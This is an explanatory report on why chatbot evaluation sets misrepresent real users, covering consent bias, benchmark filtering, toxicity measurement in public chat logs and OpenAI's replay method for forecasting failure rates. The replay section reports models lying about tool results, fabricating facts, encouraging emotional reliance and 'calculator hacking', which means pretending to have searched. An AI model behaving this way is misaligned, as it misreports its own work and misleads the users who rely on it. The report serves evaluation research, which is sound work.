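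A random sample from February would accurately describe how people used the chatbot that month, but it wouldn't reliably predict how a new version will perform with new customers or with those the company hopes to win back. To predict that, the company should sample from the first conversations of everyone who tried the chatbot, including people who later left.

Customers who opt out of data use still use the chatbot, but they are also missing from the log available to the evaluator. Companies sometimes exclude whole types of use. For example, OpenAI's published statistics on ChatGPT use for September 2026 leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use.

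A company can look for consent bias by comparing people who refuse with people who agree, using something it may lawfully know about both. In their study of crowdworkers, Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. This is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in how they used ChatGPT.

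Heavy users can also dominate a log. Ten people with 100 conversations each supply as many conversations as 1,000 people with one each. Whether this is a problem depends on what the company is claiming. If the chatbot fails in 1% of the heavy users' conversations and 5% of the others', its failure rate per conversation is 3%, but the average across the 1,010 people is almost 5%. Both figures are correct, so the company should say which it is reporting. To estimate the average per person, it can divide each conversation's weight by the number of conversations that person had.

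### How WildBench and Arena-Hard choose their prompts

Even a benchmark built from real conversations can leave out most careless and hostile inputs. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, began with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They applied these filters:

- They removed messages shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000 (a token is a word or part of one).
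- They removed conversations with more than five exchanges, conversations in languages other than English and toxic conversations.
- They discarded near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, partly so that one person's similar requests would not recur.
- Three language models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the team dropped those that all three considered easy or very easy.
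- The team drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random. Human reviewers removed nonsensical ones, and 1,024 tasks made the final set.

WildBench's filters would exclude the message "Where is my parcel?" because it is too short. They would also exclude a conversation in which a customer needed six exchanges to get an answer, and might exclude one in which a customer swore at the chatbot after waiting a week. Lin and colleagues kept the mix of task categories, such as coding and creative writing, close to that of the original conversations, and they call the resulting distribution natural. That may be fair for the categories, but the filters clearly changed the share of short, abusive and confused messages.

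In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe how they built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. A language model gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, including complexity, domain knowledge and specificity. The specificity point required a prompt to ask for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". The team discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, which removed groups of prompts like "hi". They took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, however common the topic was, and made sure that the final 500 contained no personal information or offensive content.

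A message without a tracking number would lose the point for specificity, and most routine questions about parcels would lose several more. This is reasonable for a capability test, because a greeting that every model can answer does not help anyone choose between them. Li and colleagues tested their method on WildChat by comparing 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs with confidence, against 75.6% for the random prompts. Their rankings also matched Chatbot Arena's votes more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.915 compared with 0.455.

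Random prompts did badly here because the aim was to reproduce a ranking based on votes. When Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether failures would rise or fall after release, random traffic did far better than a set of hard cases. In its post introducing Arena-Hard, Arena notes that developers generally use benchmarks to choose models, not as "ground truth certification of performance". It also acknowledges that using language models to select the prompts may have biased the set.

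The latest versions of WildBench and Arena-Hard still focus on difficult tasks. Ai2's *WildBench* repository lists version 2, from May 2024, which has the 1,024 tasks described above. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new difficult prompts, on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, plus 250 for creative writing, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). The new prompts cover more subjects, but nothing in that description suggests that they restore prompts from careless or hostile users.

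Filtering becomes a problem when someone makes a claim about the inputs that were removed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) tests image generators on prompts from a public voting site, after removing explicit content, personal data and "invalid" prompts, such as requests to edit a picture that was not attached. A released image generator will still receive requests like these. The paper nevertheless describes results on a test set from this source as an "unbiased estimate" for real-world prompts. At best, they are unbiased for the prompts that passed the filters.

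### Counting the losses

Suppose the parcel company's customers send 10,000 messages, of which 700 are careless or strange and 300 are hostile. Half of the hostile messages come from people who refuse consent. Moderation removes 80% of the remaining hostile messages, and a quality filter removes 90% of the careless or strange ones. For simplicity, assume that every ordinary message is kept.

| Stage | Ordinary | Careless or strange | Hostile | Total |
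|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 9,000 | 700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| After consent | 9,000 | 700 | 150 | 9,850 |
| After moderation | 9,000 | 700 | 30 | 9,730 |
| After the quality filter | 9,000 | 70 | 30 | 9,100 |

Careless, strange and hostile messages have fallen from 10% of the total to 1.1%. This is the mix that wrongly made model B look better than model A. The company has kept 91% of its messages, so anyone who saw only that figure might think the cleaning was light.

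The company can reverse some of the losses because it still has the 120 hostile messages that moderation removed and the 630 careless or strange ones that failed the quality filter. If it put them back, A would fail on 1.79% of the set and B on 1.95%. The true rates are 2.06% and 2.37%, so both estimates would still be too low, but A would correctly have the lower failure rate. The company cannot restore the 150 hostile messages lost at consent, and may not know how many there were.

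Real filters also remove ordinary messages. A filter that removed half the messages in every stratum would shrink the set without changing the proportion of messages in each stratum. The auditor should therefore compare removal rates between strata, which requires sorting at least a random sample of messages into strata before the first filter runs.

Running filters in sequence can also make the later filters' rejection counts too low. For example, a misspelt insult that moderation removes never reaches the quality filter, so it isn't counted there. The company can avoid this by running every filter on every message it may use and recording all the results. Someone should also read a random sample of the rejected messages, since a label such as "invalid" may cover anything from spam to unfinished messages that customers sent by accident.

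### Questions for a dataset's documentation

An auditor can check any dataset's documentation for answers to the following questions. If an answer is missing, the auditor should record the loss as unknown, not as zero.

- What claim does the score support, and which people and inputs does that claim cover?
- How did contributors hear about the project, and how many people declined, failed a check or dropped out?
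- Did contributors bring their own problems or receive them from the researchers, and what exactly did the instructions say?
- What behaviour could have cost a contributor payment or access to the platform?
- When did collection take place, how did the team look for AI-written inputs, and what did it do with them?
- How many inputs came from the most active 1% of contributors, and did the team limit contributions per person?
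- If the inputs came from customers, which accounts did the company exclude, and does the set include people who stopped using the product?
- What rule did each filter apply, how many inputs did it remove from each stratum, and has anyone read a sample of them?
- Did the team alter the inputs it kept, for example by correcting spelling, masking numbers or merging duplicates?
- Do the published conclusions cover any kind of input that the team removed?

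## Comparing an evaluation set with real chat logs

An auditor can use a dataset's documentation to identify inputs that are probably missing, then check by comparing the dataset with a deployment log, a record of conversations between a released system and its users. The parcel company may have such a log. Outsiders and companies that have not yet released a system have to use public logs, which have their own selection problems.

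### Making the comparison

The log should come from the same product and users that the score is meant to describe. For a chatbot already in use, the best choice is a random sample of its recent conversations, excluding tests by staff. These tests can make up much of a small log. *EduWild* (2026) covers 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers built, and only 900 came from end users, mostly students. The rest came from the teachers and from colleagues trying the chatbots out.

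The auditor then puts both collections into the same form. If the evaluation set consists of opening messages, the auditor should compare it with the opening messages in the log, leaving out what people typed later. The next step is to run the same software, with the same settings, on both collections and compare these features:

- **Toxicity:** the share of user messages that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags as abusive, sexual or otherwise harmful.
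- **Length:** the median and the extremes, since a few huge messages can distort an average.
- **Language:** the share of messages in each language, and the share that mix languages.
- **Intent:** what users want, such as to look up a fact or get help with writing.
- **Turns:** the number of exchanges in a conversation, where one exchange is a user's message and the reply.

For features with several categories, such as language and intent, the Jensen–Shannon divergence summarizes the differences in one number. As before, *P* is a category's share of the chat logs and *Q* is its share of the evaluation set, and *M* is the average of the two.

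divergence = ½ × sum of *P* × log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* × log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The result is 0 if all the shares match and 1 if the collections have no category in common. An evaluation can mislead even when the value is small. In the invented evaluation set, 98.9% of inputs were ordinary, compared with 90% in real use. The divergence is only 0.03, yet that mix made the worse model look better. The auditor should therefore report the shares too.

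An evaluation set can also match the chat logs on each feature separately but lack some combinations of features. For example, it might have the right proportion of messages without a tracking number and the right proportion of long conversations, but no long conversations in which the customer never finds the number.

Comparing published figures is risky because researchers count differently. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 154 languages in a million conversations from a website where people try out language models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports 65 in the same dataset, using a different language detector. Researchers also define "turn" differently. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.01 turns for public threads involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and 2.54 for WildChat. The first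 figure counts every post as a turn, while the second counts a message and its reply as one turn.

### Toxicity in WildChat and five other datasets

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, and let anyone use them without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They then ran OpenAI's moderation tool on user turns from WildChat and five other datasets.

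| Dataset | Source of the user turns | Flagged user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Expert writers | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to share a conversation | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for trying out models | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free, anonymous chatbot | 6.05% |

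These figures are dated because they cover models from 2023 and early 2024. Most of the datasets were also used to train models rather than evaluate them, but people often build evaluation sets in the same ways. A set of expert-written prompts like Dolly would contain almost none of the kind of toxic messages that WildChat's users sent.

The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a random sample of only 1,000 examples. If these were conversations of average length, the 95% range from chance alone would be roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. Because toxic turns tend to occur together, the range could be somewhat wider, but the difference from WildChat is still clear.

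Most of WildChat's excess is sexual content, which made up 88.51% of its flagged user turns. Without it, WildChat's flagged share would fall from 6.05% to about 0.7%. Open Assistant had very little sexual content, so its flagged share would remain about 0.5%. WildChat's flagged share is more than 11 times Open Assistant's with sexual content included, but about 1.4 times without it. The calculation is rough because the category figures in the paper's appendix don't quite agree with those in the main text.

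Few customers will ask a parcel company's chatbot for erotica, but some will insult it. WildChat gives much weaker evidence that crowdsourced data lack insults than that they lack sexual requests. Whether a sexual request counts as hostile input also depends on whether the system should refuse it.

### When classifiers disagree

Zhao and colleagues also ran a second classifier, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns. At least one of the two tools flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, so they agreed on little more than a third of the flagged turns. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them toxic. They don't say how many they read, but the result suggests that each tool missed many toxic turns.

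The classifier's settings also affect the measured toxicity rate, as two collections of conversations that people made public illustrate. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, and flagged 4.1% of user turns. *sharetrawl*, a larger collection last updated in September 2026, required a score of at least 0.5 and flagged 1.69% of all turns, including the chatbots' replies. Three other classifiers flagged between 2.79% and 4.80% of the turns they scored in *sharetrawl*. Measuring an evaluation set with one tool and a chat log with another could therefore show a large gap where there is none.

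The flagged rate also depends on whether a study counts conversations or turns. Zheng and colleagues report flagged content in about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with the 3.08% of user turns in the table. They counted a conversation as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it, including one from the model.

Staff can correct the classifier's rate by checking some messages by hand. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the messages in the parcel company's log as abusive. Staff read 200 of the flagged messages and agree that 150 are abusive. They also read 1,000 unflagged messages and find ten abusive ones. The true share is then about 2% × 0.75 + 98% × 0.01, or 2.5%. About two-fifths of the abuse is in unflagged messages, so staff would have missed it if they had read only the flagged ones.

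The staff need to repeat the check on the evaluation set. In this example, the classifier wrongly flags about 0.5% of harmless messages. If that rate is the same in the evaluation set, the classifier will flag about 0.5% of the messages there even if none are abusive.

Researchers often check only the messages that a classifier picked out. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model as a classifier to find users who questioned a chatbot's answer, either by asking for evidence or by disputing it. It found such questioning in 30.3% of relevant exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. One person reviewed 200 examples of each behaviour and agreed with 89% of the labels for requests and 92% for disputes. Nobody measured how many examples the classifier missed. If it caught 90% of the exchanges with such questioning in ShareChat but only 75% in WildChat,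 and its labels were equally accurate in both, the true rates would be about the same.

### How conversations get into public logs

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain conversations from people who used a free service after its operators told them the conversations might be published. ShareChat and sharetrawl contain conversations that people had on commercial chatbots and later made public through share links. GrokSet's users were already posting in public. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to donate their ChatGPT histories, which form the InVivoGPT dataset.

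| Log | How conversations enter | What the release leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People use a free chatbot without an account after agreeing twice to data sharing | Personal details; 14,743 conversations reserved for WildBench; in the largest public release, conversations flagged as toxic |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People try out models on a free site without registering, and consent through its terms of use | Conversations in which the team found personal information |
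| ShareChat | People create public share links, which researchers find in web archives | Personal details |
| sharetrawl | People create public share links, which the maintainers find in archives, code repositories, forums and social media | Material caught by a child-safety screen; conversations that people ask to have removed |
| GrokSet | People post on X in threads where Grok replies | Threads with fewer than two turns; the text of the posts, which researchers must download from X using ID numbers |
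| InVivoGPT | Paid volunteers request their ChatGPT histories and donate them | Everything, because the team does not share the data |

The public version of WildChat-4.8M, WildChat's largest release, has only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Yan and colleagues count 3.2 million conversations in WildChat, and Karnam and colleagues count 4.7 million in a fuller version, so the public version seems to lack about a third of the collection. An auditor who measured toxicity in the public version might wrongly conclude that a polite evaluation set was realistic.

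GrokSet has a similar problem because X may have removed Grok's worst replies before the researchers collected the data. Detoxify flagged only 0.09% of the replies, a rate that Migliarini and colleagues therefore treat as a lower bound. They released only ID numbers, which respects the wishes of people who later delete their posts but also means the dataset shrinks over time, perhaps losing embarrassing exchanges first.

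Researchers who use these logs often filter them again. When LMSYS built *ToxicChat* (2023), a hand-labelled set for testing moderation tools, the team first removed "noisy" content and anything not in English. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as unfiltered, but its sample of 100,000 conversations leaves out those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Researchers can't use either sample to measure how often careless or hostile inputs occur.

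### Anonymity and consent

A free chatbot that needs no account may attract people who want to do things they would avoid elsewhere, because they have no account for the operator to close. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity may have raised WildChat's toxicity. They add that members of several Reddit forums may be overrepresented because the link was shared there. They also say many users probably worked in IT, since the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. Some of the hostile users pasted in attack prompts that were circulating online.

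Zheng and colleagues say that most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and people testing a model often try to break it. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that models refused about 2.5% of requests in samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in samples from WildChat. The two services ran different models, so differences between their users may not explain the whole gap.

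Hostile use can also vary between models on the same site. Zheng and colleagues found that users sent at least one flagged message in 22.8% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only 5.0% of those with GPT-4 and 3.2% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. People who wanted explicit text may have sought out the larger Vicuna, or a few people may have used it heavily. Either way, the site's overall rate would poorly predict the rate for any one model.

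Collections of shared links are probably biased in the other direction. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to self-selection, because people tend to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. The two teams also ran the tool at different times and possibly in different versions, which may explain some of the difference. As sharetrawl's maintainers warn, people also share what they find funny or outrageous, which skews these collections in another way.

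Asking for consent can keep sensitive uses out of a log. Before WildChat's users could type anything, they had to agree that their data "may be published or shared". Someone with a question about a divorce or a rash might have closed the page, or left out the details that made the question hard.

Privacy limits what an auditor can do about this. The parcel company shouldn't read private conversations just to improve its sample. It can run classifiers on its own secure systems, keep only the counts, and ask users' permission before staff read any text. But staff have to read messages to check the classifier by hand, so users who refuse permission can still bias the estimate of its error rate.

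### WildChat and Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with a log whose users had not signed up to have their conversations published. The log came from the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and covered April to September 2024. The researchers excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new. Filters removed personal details before the researchers received the conversations, and the paper reports only totals and averages that each cover more than 200 users. Microsoft cannot release the data, so outsiders can't check the Copilot results.

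Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead sampled about 250 people who had used it on one day, about 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 49 days, plus about 250 who had used it on 50 days or more. This gave them 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. About half of the sampled users had used Copilot on at least 26 days, a far larger share than among all Copilot users. An average over the whole sample would therefore be misleading, so they reported light users (1 to 10 days), middle users (11 to 25 days) and heavy users (26 days or more) separately. For WildChat, which has no accounts, they treated each IP address as a user.

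A language model then sorted the conversations by intent and subject. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between WildChat and light Copilot users was 0.34 for intent and 0.28 for subject, compared with 0.26 and 0.19 for heavy users. WildChat therefore looks more like the conversations of heavy Copilot users than those of light users. The table lists some of the subjects that contributed to this result.

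| Subject | Light Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Health | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |

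Even light WildChat users asked for help with creative writing more than three times as often as heavy Copilot users did. The WildChat users asked much less about shopping, travel and the home, topics closer to a parcel company's business.

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI. Their data clearly show that it differs from Copilot, but Copilot may not be typical either. Some of the difference between the logs comes from the product, because people who open a chatbot in a search engine often want to search. At the start of the study period, 62.4% of Copilot conversations were simple factual lookups, compared with 32.2% in WildChat, and 5.3% were attempts to reach a particular website, which WildChat users almost never made.

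Comparing subjects also gives a rough test of whether WildChat's consent screens discouraged sensitive questions. Health and finance are both less common in WildChat, as we would expect if the screens had that effect. But excluding creative writing and programming, health makes up about 7% of light users' conversations on both services, and business and finance about 10%. The lower shares in WildChat could therefore reflect how much writing and programming people did there. Consent may still have had an effect, since people may have asked about health on both services but kept their most private questions out of WildChat.

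We can't tell from the study whether WildChat overstates toxicity. The researchers started with about 3.2 million conversations, which matches the size of the public release that excludes flagged conversations.

Many of WildChat's conversations apparently came from software that programmers had connected to the free service. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, a prompt to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group, occurred 200,698 times. Others were for labeling terms in financial text or reformatting lists of ingredients. Zheng and colleagues also found batches of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that may have come from scripts.

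Most of WildChat's templated traffic came after August 2024, so the main Copilot comparison uses only earlier conversations. This traffic may also explain why WildChat's average user message grew from 296 tokens in the 2024 release to 1,993 in the later one, while its average conversation shrank from 2.54 turns to 1.61. An auditor who compared an evaluation set with the later release could wrongly conclude that the set's messages were far too short. But for a company that sells access to a model through software, templated requests may belong in the target population.

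Hicke and Tomlinson also checked one of their classifiers by hand, a language model that judged whether the chatbot completed each user's task. They labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves and agreed with each other on only 62% of those they could compare. Many of the conversations that the model had called incomplete contained no definite task, such as one in which the user only said hello. They therefore treat the completion rate as a sign of how concrete people's requests were. Without the hand check, an auditor might have mistaken it for the chatbot's success rate.

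### Donated ChatGPT histories

InVivoGPT avoids one problem with WildChat because its users wrote their messages before anyone asked to study them. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users on Prolific and asked them to request their chat histories this way and donate them. The 300 donors supplied about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

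Karnam and colleagues then compared the donors with heavy WildChat users. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the researchers randomly selected 300 of the 837 internet addresses in WildChat that met the same conditions. The donors averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 2.6 for the heavy WildChat users and 1.7 for WildChat as a whole. Their conversations also lasted 16.6 hours on average, against 0.4 hours, presumably because some people returned to the same conversation days later.

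An evaluation set that matched WildChat's conversation lengths could still have conversations much shorter than ChatGPT's. It could then leave out facts that careless users add only after several exchanges, and problems that appear only in long conversations. But the difference in length doesn't show that being observed made WildChat's users stop early. ChatGPT lets account holders reopen old conversations, while WildChat had no accounts. Some of WildChat's apparent heavy users may also have been programs sending one request at a time, or several people sharing an IP address.

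The donors are paid volunteers, so the sample has the same selection problems as crowdwork. They received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey, and could earn more by donating other files. All of them used Prolific, 61% were men, and only four were 65 or older. The activity requirement excluded people who had tried ChatGPT a few times and given up. People with embarrassing or hostile histories could also decline to take part. Donation prevents being watched from affecting what people type, but researchers still see messages only from people who agree to share them.

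### What a public log can support

A public log can show that real people send a kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that some WildChat users switched languages within a message or changed the subject halfway through a conversation. If a general-purpose evaluation set contains neither, its builders have a reason to add both. The log doesn't have to be representative, because one genuine example is enough to show that people send such input.

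A real chat log can help an auditor compare two candidate evaluation sets. If the same classifier finds incomplete requests in 12% of the log, 10% of the first set and 1% of the second, the first set is closer to the log on that feature. The auditor should repeat the comparison with logs that have different biases, such as WildChat and ShareChat. If the same set is closer to both logs, the conclusion is less likely to depend on how one log's users were recruited.

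The shares in a public log are much weaker evidence of prevalence in another product. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can use WildChat and ShareChat to get a range of plausible mixes. If one model has the lower estimated failure rate under every mix, the developer has some reason to prefer it, although the real mix could lie outside the range. Researchers have also replayed WildChat conversations to test whether the dataset can predict the failure rate itself.

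Public logs also go out of date. WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025, before many current models existed. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, over six months Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because newcomers had different habits. An old log may therefore misrepresent today's users even if the people in it have barely changed.

The parcel company can't learn from any of these logs what share of its customers forget their tracking numbers. If the true share is 8%, a random sample of 1,000 of its own conversations would usually give an estimate within 1.7 percentage points of that figure.

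## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates

A company with a suitable chat log can also use it as the test, by having a new model answer conversations that people had with its current model. OpenAI described its version of this method, which it calls deployment simulation, in June 2026. Nobody wrote the messages for a test, so typing errors, half-finished requests and attempts at abuse appear as often as they do in the log.

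### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the method, follow five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every message the same chance of selection.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the released product.
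4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The team then fixes the grading instructions for each kind it wants to track, and the share of replies that show it becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the team grades the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the result with the forecast.

Suppose the parcel company replays 10,000 customer messages from last month, and the new chatbot gives a wrong delivery date in 150 of its replies. The forecast failure rate is 1.5% per reply, not per customer.

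A language model grades the conversations both before and after the release. If it misses half of all failures each time, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured later even though both are half the true rate. A good match therefore shows that the replay resembles real use, but someone still has to check the grader's accuracy by hand.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

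For nine kinds of content, the team could compare the replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an evaluation set of real prompts that had caused failures in earlier models. With three changes of model, this gave 27 cases. For each, the team used both methods to predict whether the failure would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
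|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The replay outperformed the other method only on large changes. On small ones, neither did much better than chance, but a wrong guess about a small change does little harm.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, which the team counted as an error. This is a real weakness, since a test that every model passes can't register a change. But without extremism, the replay got nine of the ten remaining large changes right and Challenging Prompts got seven, a gap that could easily be chance. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts the team froze before seeing the outcomes. The replay got all four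 right and Challenging Prompts got two.

Replaying conversations predicts whether a failure rate will rise or fall by comparing estimates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the real figure is 10.

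Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay, compared with about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay as it was for GPT-5.2.

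### Failed forecasts and corrections

The replay was closer than this no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The team had predicted in advance that the replay would do better overall. The table shows some of the replay's best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
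| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The replay's forecast for it was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have given a figure about three times too low. But the replay predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly.

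The overall result depends heavily on a few behaviours because the scoring rule gives more weight to common ones. The replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. The result is therefore weak evidence either way about how the method would do with another model.

The replay did predict rates more accurately than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much, and selecting those behaviours afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for each one. OpenAI's summary gives the comparison only for these behaviours. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the favourable figures for predicting the direction of change but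 mentions neither the failed overall comparison nor the 21-fold error.

The research paper discusses its problems much more openly and reports corrections that the team made after seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

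The researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured their method. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. A programming error had also made the rates they derived from Challenging Prompts less accurate. Before the mistakes were corrected, the replay's rates were better than the Challenging Prompts rates for eight of nine kinds of content. A result that good would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time if the replay had no real advantage. After the correction, the replay's rates were better for six of nine, and that probability rose to 4.7%. The researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

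A replay can also reveal failures nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught it before release. They tested this retrospectively, on a single behaviour that was fairly common at the time. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new.

### Changed inputs and unfaithful conditions

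A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the released model works. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying them with GPT-5.4 itself. The messages were then right, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment (or from chance). The calculation is:

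forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 60. Changed inputs made the forecast too low by a factor of two and the test environment by a factor of three, for a combined factor of six. If the real rate were 12 instead, the two errors would partly cancel, and the method would seem more accurate than it is.

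For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will type.

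Replaying conversations is harder when the chatbot uses tools. If the parcel company replays "where is my parcel?" a month later, the tracking system will show that the parcel has arrived, which makes a difficult question easy. The company should therefore save what the tracking system returned at the time. But the saved results won't cover anything a new chatbot looks up that the old one didn't, and the company can't let an untested chatbot issue real refunds as a test.

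Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model, acting as judge, then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had little information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A better judge might still have spotted the difference, and OpenAI's employees are an unusual group of users.

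Inputs also change while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although product changes during those weeks may explain some of this. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Who is missing from the replay

The ChatGPT study left out several groups of conversations:

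- those of people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode separate from ordinary saved conversations
- those from business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise
- those from the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- those from Codex
- those with file attachments
- those of OpenAI's own employees

Leaving out employees probably made the sample more realistic, but the other exclusions may have removed difficult users. People with something to hide have a reason to open a Temporary Chat or refuse data use. A person who doesn't want to describe an error message may upload a photo of it. Attackers may well use the API to send thousands of automated prompts. The parcel company's customers may also use the API without knowing it, if the company built its chatbot on an OpenAI model.

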